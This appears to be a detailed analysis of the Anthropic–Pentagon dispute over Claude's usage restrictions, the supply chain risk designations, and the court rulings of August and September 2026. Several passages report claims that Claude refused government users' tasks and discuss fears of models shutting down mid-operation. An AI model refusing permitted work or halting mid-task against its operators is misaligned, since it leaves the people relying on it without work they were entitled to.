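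This is probably the meeting of 4 December 2025 that Michael described in his sworn declaration. If his account is right, the Pentagon's alarm at the answer was understandable, since nobody can negotiate an exception in two minutes. CDR Salamander, who had planned operations at the allied headquarters in Kabul, compared Anthropic's terms to the "national caveats" that governments placed on their troops in Afghanistan. A district might have 2,500 allied soldiers on paper, but commanders could send only 100 of them into combat. He concluded that the Pentagon's decision was unavoidable.

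The comparison is weaker than it looks because an allied government could hold its soldiers back, while Anthropic could not have stopped an officer from using Claude against the missile without calling first. Doing so might have put the Pentagon in breach of contract. Claude might have refused the task, but the Pentagon could have checked for that by testing it beforehand.

Other parts of Michael's story don't fit the court record well. Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions before the dispute became public, so his complaint about 25 pages seems to concern terms that were no longer at issue. He did not mention mass surveillance or Anthropic's argument about Claude's reliability. He said Hegseth gave the company a week, but according to Heck's undisputed account, it had three days.

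Michael also said that Anthropic pulled out on the Thursday before the deadline, calling Trump a dictator, Elon Musk "a Stalin" and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Hitler. He was presumably paraphrasing, and he did not say who made the remarks. Amodei publicly refused that Thursday, but Michael was still negotiating with him six days later.

The interview was also awkward for the government's lawyers. According to Reuters, they had told Lin that the designation stemmed from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms and had nothing to do with its views on AI safety. Michael instead described a fight with a politically hostile company that wanted to impose its own law. His one practical reason for the pressure on Anthropic was that the Pentagon was "single-threaded on this one vendor" and Hegseth needed time to bring in others. That explains why Hegseth wanted to settle the terms quickly,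 but it is a poor explanation for banning the company from unrelated civilian agencies.

### Lutnick and Tom Brown

By contrast, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Axios "We trust Anthropic" when asked in an interview on Tuesday 1 September whether he trusted Amodei. Speaking during a meeting of G20 innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, he said the company had done what the administration asked and was "back on the right side", as Curi reported in *Lutnick* (2026). The next day he told Bloomberg that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

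Lutnick did not say what Anthropic had done. He was most likely referring to a separate clash earlier in the year, when the administration placed export controls on the company's most advanced models. In late June he allowed companies and agencies to use Mythos after he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*, 2026). After meeting Amodei at the G7 summit that month, Trump said he no longer saw Anthropic as a national security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly" (Constantin, *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*, 2026). None of this involved the "all lawful uses" clause that the Pentagon had asked for.

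Lutnick could speak with some authority about export controls, because the Commerce Department administers them through its Bureau of Industry and Security, but he had no say over what the military buys. He may also have wanted to show that he was the official AI companies should deal with. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) described Commerce and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as competing for influence over AI policy, with each running one day of the summit. A White House spokesperson called this "fake news" and said the President's team was working closely together.

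Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, was the company's guest on Lutnick's day. Lutnick invited him to introduce himself, saying the ministers probably did not know him well. Brown said he loved Trump's post that week defending data centers, and that they bring jobs, tax revenue and more power for the grid. Curi quoted a source who said officials had planned to avoid discussing data centers at the summit because the subject was sensitive before the midterm elections.

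Brown's appearance was part of a longer effort to repair relations. He had held several conversations with Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, and Curi credited him with much of the improvement. She reported that personality differences had worsened the earlier clash, and that Anthropic was giving Brown a larger role in its dealings with the White House. His outreach seems to have worked with the officials he met. But Curi mentioned no talks between Brown and Hegseth or Michael, and a friendlier negotiator would not be enough to resolve a dispute over contract terms.

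### Michael's post of 3 September

On 3 September, the day after Brown's appearance, Michael wrote on X that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" at the Pentagon "and for the Defense Industrial Base", meaning the companies that supply the military. He ended the post by thanking readers for their attention to the matter, a signature phrase of Trump's. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, took the post as a sign that the administration did not entirely agree about Anthropic.

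Lin had canceled only the Section 3252 designation, and the Section 4713 designation was still in force. Michael's post therefore did not contradict Lin's decision, at least as far as the Pentagon itself was concerned, although the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026) presented it as a contradiction. Michael's spokespeople did not explain the post when FedScoop asked, but legal experts told the publication that he was probably referring to the Section 4713 designation.

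Michael's phrase about the defense industrial base is more doubtful, and contractors could not tell from it how much he meant to prohibit. It could mean only that suppliers may not build Claude into the technology they sell to the Pentagon, which a Section 4713 designation can plausibly require. It could also mean that military contractors must avoid Anthropic altogether. Lin had vacated that secondary boycott a week earlier, and Section 4713 is a procurement law that gives the Pentagon no control over a contractor's unrelated business.

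Simona Grossi, a professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, told FedScoop that the government would have to explain how it could apply the remaining designation without violating Lin's injunction. The injunction barred the government from giving effect to the Hegseth Directive, which had ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic. The government could reply that only the D.C. Circuit has the power to review a Section 4713 designation, and that Lin had left this one in place. On the day of Michael's post, government lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that they disagreed with Anthropic about how much weight her ruling should carry there.

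The trade publication MeriTalk added to the confusion on 28 August when it wrote that the Pentagon's industrial partners had to remove all Anthropic software from their networks by 29 September under the President's directive. The night before, Lin had barred agencies from enforcing that directive.

Jessica Tillipman, who heads government procurement law studies at George Washington University, said Lutnick and Michael were at odds. "It seems contradictory because it is," she told FedScoop. She said the designation had never made sense and pointed to reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos.

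Both officials could be right, because Lutnick described how much the administration trusted the company and Michael described its legal status. Section 4713 leaves the decision to the head of each agency, so the Pentagon may exclude a supplier that the Commerce Department trusts. But the designation depends on a finding that someone might sabotage or subvert Anthropic's products. If Lutnick's "we" meant the whole administration, the Pentagon was enforcing a finding that the administration no longer believed. Trump's remark in June is harder to reconcile with the designation, which was still in force in September, because Hegseth answers to him.

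Grossi, who had filed a brief in San Francisco supporting Anthropic, thought the mixed messages would hurt the company because others might avoid it "for fear of becoming the administration's next target." The fear had not deterred every customer, since FedScoop found that the Federal Communications Commission had ordered Claude as recently as July. Military contractors had more reason to worry, because Michael had addressed the post partly to their industry.

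### Michael's remarks of 10 September

Michael explained his post a week later at a conference of the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group for military suppliers. Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that he accused Anthropic of shopping for a favorable court in San Francisco and called the Washington case "the more important one". He described the D.C. Circuit as a higher court and "more of a national security-oriented forum", and expected its decision within a month or two. Until then, he said, Anthropic remained a supply chain risk because that court had not blocked the designation. This confirmed that his post had referred to Section 4713.

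The complaint about forum shopping has little merit. Anthropic could probably have brought its first suit in a federal district court in Washington, so it did choose San Francisco, but its headquarters are there and it is not unusual for a company to sue where it is based. Michael's praise for the D.C. Circuit's outlook suggests that he also cared which judges would decide the case.

He had a better argument that the Washington case was more important, at least for the Pentagon's own purchases, because the surviving designation covers a wider range of technology than the one Lin struck down. But the Associated Press had good reason to call the Washington case "narrower". It concerned one designation by one department, while Lin's ruling also protected Anthropic's sales to civilian agencies and its private business with military contractors. The D.C. Circuit also could not overturn her decision,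 because appeals from her court go to the Ninth Circuit.

Michael told reporters afterwards that the move away from Anthropic on classified systems was about 90 percent complete. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because the chosen model might have fallen behind its rivals. This gave the Pentagon a reason to bring in other suppliers regardless of either designation.

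## The Pentagon replaces Claude in its systems

The Pentagon had been removing Claude for almost six months when Lin ruled on 27 August, and it continued to do so afterwards. On 27 February, Trump and Hegseth had each allowed six months for the phase-out, a period that ended on the day of the ruling. By then officials were working to a later deadline of 29 September and had probably moved most of the classified work to other companies' models.

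### The two removal memos

In March, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave every part of the Pentagon 180 days, or until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. They also had to remove the company from the lists and marketplaces through which the Pentagon buys technology. The ban also applied to military suppliers' current and future contracts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dated her memo 5 March in its findings. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, based on a copy of the memo, gives the date as 6 March and says senior leaders received the memo the following Monday, the day Anthropic sued.

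Davies told officials to start with systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). People who really feared sabotage would be expected to start there, because a corrupted model could do the most harm in those systems. But the military was also using Anthropic's products in its operations in Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to something else. Relying on a suspected saboteur's software during a war looks odd, although taking a tool away from commanders mid-campaign is also dangerous.

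Davies also allowed for exemptions beyond the 180 days. The Star quoted a prediction that there would be "a flurry of waiver requests", partly because contractors would struggle to make sure their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic.

Davies issued a second memo on 2 April, the day Lin's preliminary injunction took effect. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found it almost identical to the first, except that it no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The new memo also restarted the 180-day period, which moved the deadline to 29 September. Davies was most likely replacing an order that relied on the blocked designation with one that did not mention it, but the Pentagon did not answer Breaking Defense's request for comment.

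The order moved slowly down the hierarchy while the injunction was in force. The Air Force did not issue its own version, less than a page long, until 21 May. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to finish by 1 September, four weeks early, to leave time for paperwork and contract changes.

### Why the removal could continue

The Pentagon needs little legal authority to remove a program from its own computers, because any customer may stop using a product. Lin had left the Pentagon free to do so in both March and August.

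The Section 4713 designation was still in force and gave the Pentagon a further basis for the removal. It is broad enough to cover most of what Davies wanted removed. The Pentagon needed this authority mainly where it wanted other companies to stop using the software, since a customer is free to change the software it uses itself but not the software its suppliers use. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September, four days before the deadline.

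The Pentagon's position still had a weak point. Lin held that the Pentagon, like eight other agencies, had broken section 558 of the Administrative Procedure Act when it ordered an end to the use of Anthropic's products, because the order relied on the Hegseth Directive and the Section 3252 designation. Anthropic could argue that the April memo was the same order with one phrase removed, and that removing the phrase did not change the motive. A customer may normally drop a supplier for any reason, but the government may not do so to punish speech.

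Lin does not seem to have thought the migration violated her injunction. Harlow told her on 30 July that the Pentagon expected to finish it by 30 September, and four weeks later she wrote that the government had been complying with the injunction for more than five months.

As the government's lawyers had pointed out in the summer, Anthropic still had its federal contracts. The Pentagon could therefore remove Claude from its systems without ending its two-year agreement of July 2025.

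| Measure | Position after the 27 August ruling |
|---|---|
| Buying models from other companies | Allowed |
| Ending contracts with Anthropic | Allowed, if the Pentagon follows procurement law and is not retaliating for speech |
| Requiring an "all lawful uses" clause in new contracts | Unaffected, because Anthropic had not challenged it |
| Excluding Anthropic under the Section 4713 designation | Unaffected, because only the D.C. Circuit could review it |
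| Removing Claude in order to carry out either Directive | Barred |
| Forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic | Barred |

The "all lawful uses" clause may be the Pentagon's simplest lawful way of keeping Claude out. Hegseth's January AI strategy required the clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, and the ruling left that requirement in place. If Anthropic bids for new work and refuses the clause, the Pentagon can reject the bid without having to show a risk of sabotage. Anthropic might still claim that the rejection was retaliation, but its case would be much weaker than the one it had against the Directives, because the same condition applies to its competitors.

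### How far the migration had got

In March few people thought the Pentagon could replace Claude quickly. Claude had been the first AI model approved for classified networks, and officials who knew the work said that staff had come to like it. Pentagon users warned that replacing it could take 18 months, or until September 2027, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). Michael recalled a "whoa moment" when defense leaders realized how indispensable Anthropic was and that they might lose access, as Ma reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (2026).

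By officials' own figures, the migration went much faster than that:

- In June Michael said that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of the transition, with minimal disruption, according to MeriTalk.
- On 26 August, the day before the ruling, the Russian business news site BFM reported that the Pentagon had removed 90 percent of Anthropic's products and would finish by the end of September (BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября*, or "The Pentagon will say goodbye to Anthropic by the end of September").
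- On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" had moved and that the rest was on track for the end of the month, Vincent reported.

Michael's September figure was for classified systems, but it is unclear whether he was counting systems, users or the amount of work. If the June and September figures measure the same thing, the migration advanced about two percentage points a week over the summer and needed to advance more than three a week to finish on time. The last systems to move are often the most difficult. BFM is a weak source on the Pentagon's progress, but if its figure was right, either the migration stalled for two weeks or officials were repeating a round number.

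Even so, most of the work had probably moved off Claude before Lin ruled, and little of Claude's old role remained by late August. The ruling would not have restored that role, because it allowed the Pentagon to choose its supplier.

The most important system involved was the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyze intelligence and plan operations. The data company Palantir supplies it, and it had included Claude. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven and other Palantir work had moved off Claude "months ago".

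Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on the CBS program *Face the Nation* on 11 October that Anthropic's AI at the Pentagon had "already been replaced" and that the change had made no difference to operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*.

Sankar was in a good position to know about Maven, and his statement fits what Michael had said a month earlier. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the Pentagon, because Palantir does not run every military system and Sankar had a commercial interest in making a change of models sound painless. In the same interview he said that the ability to switch between models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. He did not say when the work had finished, so his remark does not establish that the Pentagon met its 29 September deadline.

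Another model can also take over Claude's work in Maven while some copy of an Anthropic product remains in a contractor's tool or under a waiver. Davies had ordered the Pentagon to remove everything, but software companies build on each other's products so often that, as Breaking Defense pointed out, a user may not know that an application depends on Anthropic. Reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos also cast doubt on whether the removal was complete. As of 11 October, Claude probably no longer did the main classified work it had done in February, but it was much less certain that the Pentagon had removed all of Anthropic's products.

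### The replacement models

Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks, and after protests it added limits on surveillance to the terms, Scientific American reported. In June, Michael said the Pentagon was installing OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini on classified networks. By October, according to Sankar, the Pentagon was using models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Sankar said that people who build applications on the system choose the model themselves.

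An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. This appeals to the Pentagon, which worries about a supplier's "veto", because the developer cannot take the copy back. Anthropic could not switch off a deployed copy of Claude either, so the advantage over Claude is smaller than it sounds. The main benefit to the Pentagon is that it depends less on one company's contract terms.

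Smaller companies also hoped to benefit. Stone reported in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026) that by April, generals, combatant commanders and investors were calling defense AI startups. But Sankar's October list of replacements contained only large companies.

The Pentagon was also adding models to GenAI.mil, a separate platform for unclassified work. It launched the platform with Gemini in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Officials said at the time that Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would follow. The dispute over the two usage restrictions ended the plan to add Claude.

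The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to its enterprise generative AI portal on 31 August, four days after the ruling (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Officials had planned the additions long before, so they were not a response to Lin's decision. But they show how little the decision constrained the Pentagon's buying, since it could still add Anthropic's competitors to the platform.

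The Pentagon describes the military version of ChatGPT as a tool for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Users can chat with it, give it files, organize their work into projects and build customized versions for repeated tasks, such as filling out travel forms. Both new models are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest level for sensitive but unclassified data. Claude received the same clearance in June 2025, so a lack of security certification did not keep it off the platform.

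GenAI.mil therefore gives little information about whether the Pentagon replaced Claude successfully, because Claude was never on it and its users mostly do office work. The harder test was replacing Claude in Maven and the other classified systems, which use different suppliers, installation methods and security levels.

### The case for several suppliers

Michael argued on 10 September that the Pentagon needs several suppliers because the leading company changes every month, "maybe every week", and relying on any single model may leave it stuck with a worse one. An official told Vincent on 31 August that the Pentagon would keep building its systems in a way that "prevents AI vendor lock", in which a customer cannot easily switch suppliers.

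This is a strong argument, and the Pentagon's experience in the spring supports it. An organization that needs months to stop using one product during a war has let itself become too dependent on it. That dependence was a risk regardless of whether the Pentagon or Anthropic was right about the two usage restrictions, because Anthropic could also have gone bankrupt, raised its prices or made a bad model.

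The argument also helps the government legally. If the Pentagon would have brought in other suppliers anyway, its move away from depending on Claude looks more like ordinary management and less like punishment. Michael's statement is weak evidence of this because he made it six months after Hegseth designated the company. The better evidence is that officials promised in December 2025, before the quarrel became public, to put four companies' models on GenAI.mil.

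But that plan included Claude. Wanting several suppliers is a reason to add OpenAI, Google and xAI, not to remove Anthropic. If the lead changes as often as Michael says, Anthropic will sometimes have the best model, and soldiers will then go without it. He has to go back to the contract terms or the fear of sabotage to justify the exclusion.

Using several suppliers does not reduce the risk of sabotage much either. The government conceded in San Francisco that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. With four developers, the Pentagon has four sets of models to test and four companies that could slip something into an update. It can, however, switch quickly if a test turns up a problem, and each company has less leverage in negotiations. The policy therefore addresses Michael's worry about an "operational veto" well, but does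 little about his worry about hidden flaws.

### How the new tools perform

Michael said the transition had "been great". He said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either, and that each model suited different missions.

He gave no test results, and the comparison may have been unfair. The Pentagon had little reason to install new versions of a product it was removing, so Maven's users were probably comparing a recent ChatGPT with a Claude that was at least several months old. Their preference would still be a good reason to use ChatGPT, but it is weak evidence of which company makes the better model.

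Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person could now do it with AI in four hours. He insisted that AI was not choosing the targets and that targeting involves many steps. If his figures are roughly right, they explain why commanders were anxious about any gap between losing Claude and getting a replacement. The figures cover AI in general and do not separate the contribution of the new models from that of Claude, which did some of this work until the spring or summer.

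Two officials who used GenAI.mil spoke to Vincent anonymously at the September conference. One used the tools for "anything I can" and refused to see staff who brought in work they had not run through AI at least once, partly to make them learn. The official admitted that the technology was "not perfect".

The other official warned the Pentagon against overselling its progress. This official paid for Claude privately and could do in 20 minutes on a home computer what took four hours on government systems. The comparison overstates Claude's advantage, because the official mostly complained about the platform, and those complaints would have applied to any model on it. GenAI.mil did not let this official use the models inside an email inbox, connect them to other software or build agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. Access may have varied, since the platform's staff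 had been teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July. The official thought the Pentagon had a vision for closing the gap but still had "a lot of work to do to get there".

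## The D.C. Circuit upholds the second designation, 25 September

Anthropic and the government had filed their last briefs in the Washington case by 3 August, more than three weeks before Lin ruled in San Francisco. In early September Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that her decision was persuasive authority, which a court may find convincing but does not have to follow. The government disagreed in a filing on 3 September.

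Anthropic had probably tried something similar in the spring. Its lawyers sent the judges a letter about new legal authorities late on 26 March, the day Lin granted her preliminary injunction, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Thirteen days later, the judges refused to suspend the designation.

The August ruling did not bind the D.C. Circuit. Lin is a trial judge in another circuit, and the two designations rest on different statutes, as Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) had pointed out in April. But her findings on motive and notice were harder to disregard, because they concerned what the same officials had done in the same week.

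On Friday 25 September the court denied both of Anthropic's petitions by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Both are Trump appointees. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. The decision came sooner than the month or two that Michael had predicted on 10 September.

### How the majority read Section 4713

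Section 4713 covers the danger that "any person" could sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, at any stage from design to retirement. The person must do this so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works or the information on it. Most of the statutory argument was about the word "manipulate".

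The majority read the word broadly, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed account on a small news site. On this reading, a developer manipulates its product by training the model to refuse certain tasks, and a refusal can deny the customer the product's function. Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

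The wording gives this reading some support. Congress put "maliciously" in front of "introduce unwanted function" and left it out before "otherwise manipulate". If it had wanted every kind of supply chain risk to involve malice, it could have put the word at the start of the list.

The problem is that the definition then counts every leading AI developer as manipulating its product, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The other findings that the statute requires could narrow its use, but not by much if judges defer heavily on those too.

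The original dispute also does not fit the definition by itself. The two usage restrictions were contract terms, which can forbid a use of Claude without changing how Claude works. They suggest a risk of manipulation only if Anthropic might train Claude to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon would not accept in a contract. The majority used its evidence mostly to show that this was plausible.

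### The evidence and the control that training gives

Much of this evidence came from Anthropic. In the opinion, listed by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Katsas wrote that the company has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. He wrote that it also trains Claude to follow its constitution, which includes general principles such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had explained that these principles include respect for privacy and political freedom. Amodei had written that the training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality".

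Anthropic offers such descriptions to show that it takes safety seriously, but a judge asking whether the company can decide what a military tool will refuse to do treats them as admissions that it can. A model that follows general principles is also harder to predict than one with a short list of banned topics, because nobody can list in advance every order that might conflict with "political freedom".

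Katsas added that these restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. One of those occasions was presumably the 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the two sides had already argued over in San Francisco. If Mongan was right that the episode involved only the ordinary commercial model, it is decent evidence that Anthropic can restrict a model but weaker evidence that Anthropic would restrict the Pentagon's model.

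The majority also relied on the dispute over an overseas operation. Michael had written in his memorandum that an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive mission, and that this raised "material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. But Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic had itself put press reports into the record identifying the mission as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to those reports, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role.

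For the majority, it was enough that commanders had reason to doubt whether Claude would work the next time, and Katsas wrote that the dispute had left the Pentagon uncertain about this. The majority did not have to find interference, and an executive who asks a contractor about a raid afterward has not interfered with it.

Anthropic's main technical defense was that it has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'", so it cannot access a model the Pentagon has already installed. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." This is a good reply, because a customer can stay independent by rejecting every update only if it accepts an outdated model, and in a field moving this fast, a year-old model may be close to useless for serious work.

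Katsas and Rao had seemed skeptical of Anthropic's case at the argument on 19 May. "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," Katsas said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Both remarks apply equally to the models from OpenAI, Google and xAI that the Pentagon was installing in Claude's place. Anthropic differed from those companies by refusing the contract term, so the case for excluding it alone depends on how much that refusal reveals about its future conduct.

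### Deference and the "clean break"

The majority left the executive branch to weigh the risk that an AI model might refuse an order and cause an operation to fail against the risk that it might carry out an order badly and kill the wrong people. Katsas wrote that the Secretary had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down in the middle of an operation, Federal Times reported. He concluded that in the American system the President and the Secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

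Thayer had made much the same argument in the only outside brief that supported the government, writing that decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials who answer to the President and the public. Fifteen supported Anthropic, and their signatories included the company's allies in technology, 149 former judges, the former defense secretary Leon Panetta and the American Civil Liberties Union.

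Deference makes sense for the choice between these two dangers. A court can't measure how often Claude would refuse a task in combat, and voters can't remove a judge who guesses wrong. The argument is weaker on two earlier questions, whether the statute covers Anthropic's conduct at all and whether officials gave their real reasons, because judges routinely decide such questions. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the majority concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", so it did at least check for limits before it deferred.

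The court also had to check whether Hegseth could have used a milder measure. Katsas wrote that once Hegseth had identified the risk, he chose a "clean break" over the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every possible use of Claude by every prime contractor. This explains why the Pentagon did not try to exclude Claude from only some systems. It also seems to answer the objection that the Pentagon could have just stopped buying Claude, since Claude would still have reached military systems through other companies' products. Section 4713 lets an agency bar a supplier from subcontracts on its work as well as from direct contracts.

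In practice the break was gradual, since the Pentagon set a 180-day removal period and was prepared to accept the risk during that time. The law blog Notice & Comment noted after the May argument that the Pentagon had invoked a rarely used statute instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

### The free speech claim

The majority agreed with Anthropic that the First Amendment protects the company's advocacy on AI safety and that exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain is plainly a serious penalty. The claim failed on causation, the third thing Anthropic had to prove. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), a post by the law professor Eugene Volokh, reproduces this part of the opinion at length.

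Katsas relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon did not punish it in 2024 or 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon included the company in a $200 million award. In January 2026 Amodei published an article calling for limits and safeguards on AI-powered weapons in democracies, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after Amodei refused the "all lawful uses" clause for the final time on 26 February.

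Katsas then turned to Hegseth's post of 27 February, which attacked "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". He wrote that rhetoric like Hegseth's "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether executive action is lawful. He also read the post as mainly a complaint about the contract, and concluded that the "nub of this dispute was contractual". In the post, Hegseth had called Anthropic's conduct a textbook case of how not to do business with the Pentagon, demanded access for every lawful purpose, and accused the company of seeking a veto over military operations.

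The same three judges had hinted at this view in their order of 8 April. They described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

The January article is the most useful evidence in this account. If officials had wanted to silence Amodei on autonomous weapons, they could have acted after this long public essay on the subject, but they didn't. The account is weakest on 26 February, when Anthropic made its final refusal and its most prominent public criticism of the Pentagon's demand in the same statement. The order of events can't show which of the two Hegseth was reacting to.

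### Notice and due process

Hegseth had relied on Section 4713's exception for urgent cases to skip advance notice, and Anthropic argued that there had been no emergency.

The majority held that any mistake was harmless. On 19 March, 15 days after the first notice, the Pentagon sent Anthropic a supplemental notice with its supporting materials. Anthropic responded, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to reconsider. Katsas wrote that because the company had "already mounted a failed challenge", it could not show that an earlier chance to be heard would have helped. The majority also rejected the constitutional claim, holding that the need to move quickly allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic first and hear its objections afterwards.

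The problem with this reasoning is that if a later hearing before the same official cures the lack of an earlier one, an agency can skip the earlier one whenever it expects to confirm its own decision. Hegseth had announced on 27 February that his decision was final, so his refusal in June is weak evidence of what he would have done if he had heard Anthropic before committing himself in public. But by June the company had seen and answered the Pentagon's materials, and it got a court to review the result, which is as much as most companies get in a procurement dispute.

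### Henderson's dissent

Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone. She read "manipulate" as covering only acts that are intentionally subversive and deceptive. The word comes at the end of a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she argued that a general term in that position normally covers other things of the same kind. Anthropic had told the Pentagon openly what it would not permit. In her view, Congress did not write the law for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

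According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition. The summary must have omitted a "not", because the passages that Bot Mutiny quotes from the dissent all indicate the opposite, and the position the summary describes would have given her no reason to dissent.

Her reading can explain why "maliciously" appears only once in the list, which is the majority's best textual point. Congress may have thought only one item needed it. A programmer can introduce an unwanted function by accident, as with any software bug, so that item needed the word to exclude honest mistakes. Nobody commits sabotage by accident, and manipulation usually suggests something underhand. Both readings are defensible, but hers fits better with a law about supply chain security, while the majority's is closer to a dictionary sense of "manipulate".

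In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling. He argued that Congress's words from the time show it had a different kind of threat in mind. He acknowledged that such material cannot settle a case and that some observers had predicted courts would stop using it. But he noted that Supreme Court justices of differing outlooks have recently looked beyond the text of a law.

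Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Hegseth had already used the label as a threat on 24 February, when he gave Amodei three days to accept the clause or face designation. OpenAI, which stepped in within hours of the blacklisting, later added limits on surveillance to its own terms. If a future Secretary wanted those limits removed, the majority's reading would let him threaten OpenAI with exclusion too. If the threat worked, he would not have to carry it out, and no court would review it.

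A national security label harms a supplier far more than losing a contract does, since it also closes off subcontracts on military work and frightens customers who have nothing to do with the military. The majority could reply that suppliers that depend on military contracts always face pressure to accept the customer's terms, but that pressure normally comes from the risk of losing a contract.

Volokh noted that Henderson did not reach the First Amendment claim because she found that the statute did not authorize the exclusion. Her vote therefore does not support Anthropic's claim of retaliation, and no judge on the panel endorsed Lin's view of the Pentagon's motive.

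Her position was not very surprising. She had strongly criticized Hegseth's decision at the May argument, and in June she alone would have refused Anthropic's request for another round of briefs. But she had taken part in the April order that left the designation in force while the case went on.

### The two courts compared

The majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in Section 3252. Congress had assigned review of Section 4713 designations to the D.C. Circuit alone, so her decision did not control the outcome. The two rulings are less compatible than the majority's explanation suggests.

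| Issue | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Open bargaining over contract terms is not sabotage by "an adversary" | Training a model to refuse tasks can be manipulation by "any person" | Mostly the wording of the two statutes |
| Record | "Slim", with no evidence against Anthropic's account of its lack of access | "Ample support", including built-in restrictions and past refusals | Partly the statutes, partly a real disagreement |
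| Deference | Officials must first give an articulable basis for a prediction | The President and the Secretary balance the risks | A real disagreement |
| Motive | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term | A real disagreement, although Lin reviewed more measures |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a hearing first, since there was no emergency | A prompt hearing afterwards was enough | Partly the statutes, mostly a real disagreement |

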